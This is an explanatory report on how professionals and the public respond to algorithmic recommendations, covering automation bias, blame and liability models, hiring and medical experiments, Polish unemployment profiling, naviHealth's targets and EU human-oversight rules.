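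The first round had no AI. In the other rounds, participants saw simulated recommendations with different degrees of bias. Neutral recommendations named one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased ones named only the two candidates from one group. For moderate bias, Wilson and colleagues measured how often three real language models favoured white candidates when ranking résumés, then made the simulated recommendations favour either white or non-white candidates at those rates.

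A participant who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. For high-status jobs, 49 per cent of choices favoured white candidates, both without AI and with neutral recommendations. The share was 90 per cent when the AI was severely biased towards white candidates and 9 per cent when it was severely biased against them. When the bias was moderate, participants favoured white candidates about as often as the AI did.

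These figures give an approximate algorithmic sensitivity. A choice that favours white candidates selects both white candidates, and any other choice still selects one. A white candidate's chance of an interview was therefore about 95 per cent with severe bias in favour of white candidates and 55 per cent with severe bias against them. The difference, 0.41 when calculated from unrounded figures, is close to 0.50, the maximum the rules allowed. For low-status jobs, the difference was about 0.36.

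The candidates were equally qualified, so their résumés gave participants no reason to reject the AI's recommendations. This makes the experiment closer to a disagreement between two sound models than experiments with planted errors are. It also made the AI unusually easy to follow, because participants had to leave out one of four good candidates, and even a weak inclination to follow the AI could determine which one. A recruiter who was free to interview all four would not have to make that choice. The bias also consistently favoured one group, whereas a new random seed might help some members of each group and harm others.

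The overall results do not show selective adherence. For high-status jobs, participants followed severely biased recommendations just as closely when they contradicted stereotypes as when they matched them. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched stereotypes changed choices by 4 percentage points on average, while severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was easier to recognise. In another hiring experiment, however, with German and Turkish applicants, people with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were more likely to miss the algorithm's bias (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024).

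### Expertise, evidence, stakes and time

Dell'Acqua's recruiters rejected between a quarter and a half of the recommendations from their imperfect AIs, while Wilson and colleagues' participants mostly followed theirs. The recruiters' expertise may partly explain this difference, but they also had better grounds for disagreeing, because some of their applicants were better than others and the applications contained clues about which. The participants in the Dutch teacher experiments also had evidence against the prediction.

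The recruiters also had more at stake. The job advertisement led them to believe they were screening real applicants for a client, and they could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Wilson and colleagues paid every participant $8.65, and the teacher experiments used hypothetical decisions.

Time pressure is a less likely explanation. Wilson and colleagues gave participants four minutes per round, about a minute for each qualified candidate, whereas recruiters without AI chose to spend only 20 seconds on an application. The teacher experiments did not test time pressure.

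Comparisons within a single study are more informative about expertise, but they conflict. Experienced recruiters may have made better use of the weaker AI, but in Wilson and colleagues' study, hiring experience did not help predict participants' choices. Few of those participants were probably full-time recruiters, so this result is weak evidence about professionals.

### Live hiring and lending

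No field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how recruiters, loan officers or caseworkers respond when a vendor replaces one model with another. The European Commission's *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) examines human oversight of AI in lending and hiring, but it uses scenarios. In a randomised field experiment with 36,862 job applicants, AI-led interviews raised the pass rate in the final round by 20 percentage points compared with résumé screening, but the experiment did not compare two versions of the AI.

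A large employer could use the admissions experiment's design to compare two versions of its scoring software during an ordinary update. Suppose that, among applicants whom the versions score differently, recruiters interview 20 per cent when they see the lower score and 25 per cent when they see the higher one. The employer would need about 1,100 such applicants for each score to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the versions scored one applicant in ten differently, that would take about 22,000 applications. Detecting selective adherence would take many more, because the employer would need enough of these applicants from each minority group to estimate how much the score affects recruiters' decisions about that group.

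## Accountability: who is blamed and who must justify an override

Most professionals who use a decision aid have to answer to someone, such as a supervisor, a court or the voters. This can make them rely on the score more or less. A doctor has a reason to check the evidence herself if she must explain every diagnosis to a colleague, but if she expects to lose a lawsuit for wrongly rejecting the AI's advice, she has a reason to follow it even when she has checked the evidence and disagrees. Experiments give some support to both effects, but no study appears to have tested whether accountability changes how people respond to a random choice between comparable models.

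Some rules make it easier for professionals to follow an algorithm than to override it. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, and Allegheny County's call workers needed a supervisor's approval only to screen out a labelled report. A duty to give reasons for every decision would not favour either choice.

### A model of blame

Suppose that a judge releases a defendant when

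*p* × *C* < *D*

Here *p* is the judge's estimate of the chance of misconduct, *C* is the harm to her from misconduct, through criticism or lost votes, and *D* is the harm to her from detaining someone. If *D* is 1 and *C* is 4, she releases anyone for whom *p* is below *D*/*C*, or 0.25.

Now suppose that the algorithm recommends release, and that following this advice removes a share *d* of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. The judge's limit rises to

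*D* / ((1 − *d*) × *C*)

If *d* is 0.25, the limit is 1/(0.75 × 4), or about 0.33. Suppose she puts a defendant's risk at 30 per cent, with or without the recommendation. Without it, release has an expected loss of 0.30 × 4 = 1.2, which is more than the loss of 1 from detention, so she detains him. With it, the expected loss from release falls to 0.30 × 3 = 0.9, so she releases him.

If two comparable models disagree about this defendant and only one recommends release, the choice of model determines whether he goes free. The same is true of everyone whose risk she puts between 25 and 33 per cent. Algorithmic sensitivity is therefore the share of disputed defendants who fall in this range. If her estimates for them were spread evenly between 0 and 50 per cent, the sensitivity would be about 0.17, even though she learned nothing from the recommendation.

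Albright uses a similar model to explain why Kentucky's judges became more lenient once the state began recommending release. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, focus on the penalty for defying a recommendation instead of the protection from following one. In their model, when the algorithm recommends detention, the judge releases the defendant only if

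*p* ≤ *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ)

where *c*₁ is the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well, *c*₂ is the cost of releasing someone who then offends, and Δ is the extra cost to the judge of having released that person against advice. If *c*₁ is 1, *c*₂ is 3 and Δ is zero, the limit is again 0.25. If Δ is 1, it falls to 0.20. Where one model recommends release and the other detention, and both effects are at work, the outcome depends on the choice of model for anyone whose risk the judge puts between 20 and 33 per cent.

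Albright illustrates the penalty with a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after setting low bail for someone who later committed a lethal crime. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment. In New York City, by contrast, judges reportedly said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty makes people follow recommendations more often but never improves their decisions, because it leads them to disregard information that they have and the algorithm lacks. The distortion can be especially large when the outcome is hard to predict. In some settings, people would make worse decisions with any recommendation than with none. These results assume that the penalty exists, and its size in a particular court would have to be measured.

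One remedy they propose is to let the algorithm return "don't know" when it is least certain. This would also remove many arbitrary recommendations. But, as with the medical ensembles that abstain, the choice of model could still determine who gets a recommendation.

The first model can include a duty to justify overrides. Suppose the judge must write an explanation if she detains someone against a release recommendation, and the time and trouble add a burden of 0.2 to detaining. Her limit rises from 0.33 to 1.2/3, or 0.40, and more decisions depend on the recommendation. If she had to explain every decision in writing, the burden would be the same for both options and her limit would return to 0.33. Having to find reasons might also improve her estimate of the risk.

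### Experiments that made people answer for their performance

According to a thesis by Wilkins, psychologists had found before automation was common that people who expect to justify themselves think in more complex ways and are less prone to certain biases. Those studies mostly looked at interactions between people. Later experiments, several of them involving flying, tested whether accountability also reduces automation bias.

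Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, shows how strong automation bias can be in a simulated flying task. In the study, 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges were always accurate. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event, and students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six on average, compared with 0.2 among those without it. On six others the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.9 of these on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students with the aid underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent.

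In a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who did not.

The result was weaker for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professional training had already given most of them a sense of responsibility that instructions could not strengthen much. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation against other instruments more often, and made fewer errors. But pilots were not assigned to feel accountable, so the feeling may be more common among careful pilots.

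In both tasks, other instruments showed the right answer, so people could find it by checking. A child-protection worker whose file fits both a score of 11 and a score of 13 has no such instrument. Accountability might still make her less sensitive to the score if it leads her to give more weight to the file. It might also lead her to cite the score as a reason, because a number is easy to defend.

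*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?* comes closest to testing accountability with different models. In the experiment, 52 undergraduates used an aid to tell friends from enemies in simulated combat. The aid was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time, and some students were held accountable for their performance. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but accountability removed this difference. If the four groups were equal in size, each had only about 13 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate remaining difference. The two aids also differed in quality, as Dell'Acqua's did, so the experiment shows how accountability affects the harm from a worse aid, not the response to a different but equally accurate one.

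In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla also compare business decisions that carry more or less accountability. They vary whether advice comes from a person or an algorithm and whether participants know how accurate it is, but not which of two similar algorithms gives it.

An agency could run the missing experiment by choosing at random which model's score to display, and requiring some staff to justify every decision and others to justify only overrides. Suppose about 30 per cent of decisions are favourable, and algorithmic sensitivity is 0.05 under the first rule and 0.10 under the second. Detecting this difference with 80 per cent power would take about 10,500 disputed cases, roughly four times as many as detecting an overall sensitivity of 0.05. It would take more if each person's decisions tended to be alike, because the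 rules would be assigned to people, not cases.

### When the software leaves little choice

People may also feel less responsible if the software restricts their choices. *It's not my responsibility* (Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two realistic work simulations. In the first, 276 participants used a decision system that either restricted their choices or left them considerable freedom. Those using the restrictive system more often behaved unethically, disadvantaging customers to benefit the organisation. In the second, with 256 participants, those using the restrictive system felt less personally responsible for the harm their decisions caused and shifted the responsibility to an authority, which could be a person or the technology itself.

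This suggests that restricting overrides can make staff less motivated to check scores, as well as less able to correct them. Staff who don't see a decision as their own have little reason to ask whether the score is arbitrary. However, Jolly and colleagues did not measure how participants responded to different outputs for the same case, and an office may have supervisors, colleagues and professional rules that a simulation lacks. Their restrictive system also differed greatly from the admissions experiment, where officers had wide discretion.

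### How jurors judge doctors who reject advice

Whether following an algorithm protects a professional depends on how other people assign blame. Legal scholars had warned that doctors would avoid unusual AI recommendations, because malpractice law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this with American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) and added German doctors and members of the German public.

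Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard one, which in the first experiment was five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and that decision harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same one. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

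Both papers compare accepting advice with rejecting it. The table regroups their average ratings by the dose the patient received, which shows how changing the model would affect the doctor's position.

| Who rated the doctor | Standard dose: AI agreed | Standard dose: AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose: AI agreed | Nonstandard dose: AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
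| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(For German doctors, the paper prints the average for an accepted nonstandard recommendation as 60.07 on a scale that ends at 7. Its other figures imply 6.07.)

In 2020, Americans rated a doctor 1.2 points more reasonable if the AI had recommended the dose she chose, even though the treatment and the harm were the same either way. The increase was the same whichever dose she chose. So if two comparable models recommended different doses for this patient, the choice of model would affect how people judged the doctor as well as what she might do.

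Tacconelli and colleagues replicated the earlier pattern, but the AI's agreement added only 0.4 points, about a third as much as before. The reason is unclear. Both studies excluded many participants, and in the first, the number who remained ranged from 284 in one scenario to 401 in another. People may therefore have failed the comprehension checks more often in some scenarios, although Tobia and colleagues report that including everyone did not change their conclusions.

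German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so the ratings given by the 248 German doctors may be a better guide there than the public's. The AI's agreement raised the doctors' ratings by about 0.8 points for the nonstandard dose and 0.2 for the standard dose, but chance could easily explain the smaller increase. Among the German public, only the 0.3-point increase for the standard dose was distinguishable from zero.

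### The brain bleed that the AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes more direct evidence from an experiment in which more than 1,300 Americans decided whether a radiologist was liable in each of two invented lawsuits. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Participants sided with the patient 56 per cent of the time when the case did not mention AI, half the time when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters of the time when the AI had found it.

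Defying a correct AI warning increased a radiologist's chance of losing a lawsuit by about a third. The chance fell by only a tenth when the AI had made the same mistake, and 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* reports that jurors judged a miss similarly whether the radiologist had no AI or an AI that agreed with them. These results support McLaughlin and Spiess's idea of a penalty for defying advice better than they support protection for following it. Bail judges may still be protected when they follow advice, because a legislature's recommendation carries an authority that a hospital's software lacks.

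Suppose that a hospital could have installed either of two equally accurate models, and only one flags this bleed. A radiologist who misses the bleed would have nearly a 75 per cent chance of losing before these jurors if the hospital had installed the model that flags it, and about a 50 per cent chance if it had installed the other. She therefore has a reason to recall patients whom the AI flags, even when she thinks a flag is wrong. Patients are also less likely to sue over an unnecessary scan. One of the researchers warns in Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and that healthcare becomes more expensive for everyone.

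None of these experiments measured whether doctors respond to the threat of liability. In the Nottingham mammography study, where no patient could sue, the readers became better at dismissing false marks. Fear of liability would make them more reluctant to dismiss marks, so tests without real patients may understate how readily radiologists follow a flag. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but lawyers negotiate based on the likely verdict, and hospitals and insurers may base their policies on it too.

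### Ways to reduce the penalty for disagreeing

Telling the jurors about the AI's mistakes made them more lenient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share who sided with the patient fell from a half to a third if jurors were told how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

The radiologist's workflow also affects whether people blame them for an error. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 per cent sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it.

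Like the Douglas County caseworkers, a radiologist who reads the scan first has an independent opinion. Reading first also gives her less reason to fear blame for keeping to that opinion if the AI disagrees, whichever model the hospital uses. But it takes time, and a doctor who feels well protected might dismiss a correct warning too easily. The researchers did not test why jurors responded as they did, and real jurors would also hear experts from both sides.

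### Unemployment profiles in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. People in the third profile, rated furthest from finding work, could get very little. Staff could change the profile the computer assigned, but they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a study by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group.

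In *AI Governance in the Public Sector* (2020), Kuziemski and Misuraca attribute employees' acceptance of algorithmic profiles to a lack of time, a fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. Only the fear of repercussions concerns blame. An employee with too little time may accept a profile without worrying about the consequences of changing it, in which case protecting staff who override profiles would not help her.

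Staff may have agreed with most profiles, so the low override rate does not prove that they deferred to the computer. They also recorded the answers that the computer scored, so someone who wanted a different result could have recorded an answer differently instead of overriding the profile. Still, arbitrary differences in scoring could have greatly affected final profiles. If a new version of the scoring had put a borderline person in the third profile instead of the second, and staff had overridden profiles as rarely as before, the person's final profile would have differed between the versions about 99 per cent of the time.

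In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government could not use a ministerial regulation to set what data the system collected. The ruling did not depend on how rarely staff intervened. The government abolished profiling the following year.

### Targets at naviHealth

An employer can put more direct pressure on staff to follow an algorithm by measuring how closely they do so. The American insurer UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, which used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need rehabilitation or nursing care after leaving hospital. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported that managers had given staff targets for keeping patients' stays close to the tool's predictions, at first within 3 per cent and later within 1 per cent.

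For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is about five hours. An employee who met this target for every patient could not ignore small differences in the prediction. If an equally accurate model had predicted 17 days for the same patient, coverage would have ended about three days earlier. A target for an employee's average across many patients would give her more discretion, because she could offset a longer stay for one patient with a shorter stay for another.

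The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined staff who departed from it. They also allege an error rate of more than 90 per cent, based on the share of appealed coverage refusals that were overturned. Even if that figure is right, it does not apply to all refusals, because few patients appeal and those who do may have stronger cases.

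UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions but helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need. According to the company, coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed, and dismissed the others. The contract claim concerns plan documents that said clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. At that stage, the judge had to decide only whether the families would have a valid claim if their allegations were true. As of October 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the targets existed as STAT described them or caused wrongful refusals.

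### Rules that require human oversight

Governments often respond to concerns about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that these policies rely on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, though much of the available evidence suggests that people cannot. Oversight may then make a poor algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for its mistakes from the officials who chose it to the staff who use it. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to show that the planned oversight works.

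Allegheny County's call workers are a partial exception to this criticism because they often compensated for wrongly low scores. But their success is not evidence that staff could protect people from an arbitrary difference between two sound scores.

Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes a related argument by Ruschemeier and Hondrich that the legal distinction between automated and human decisions is too simple. A person may be formally responsible for a decision but rely so heavily on the software that her oversight has little effect. The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Algorithmic sensitivity would be one way to measure how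 strongly a lender draws on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

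These requirements address several of the pressures in the Polish and naviHealth cases, since an employee who fears punishment for an override has little real authority. They do not expressly require anyone to tell overseers that an equally accurate model would have produced a different answer, or to test whether their decisions would change with that answer.

The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, education and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
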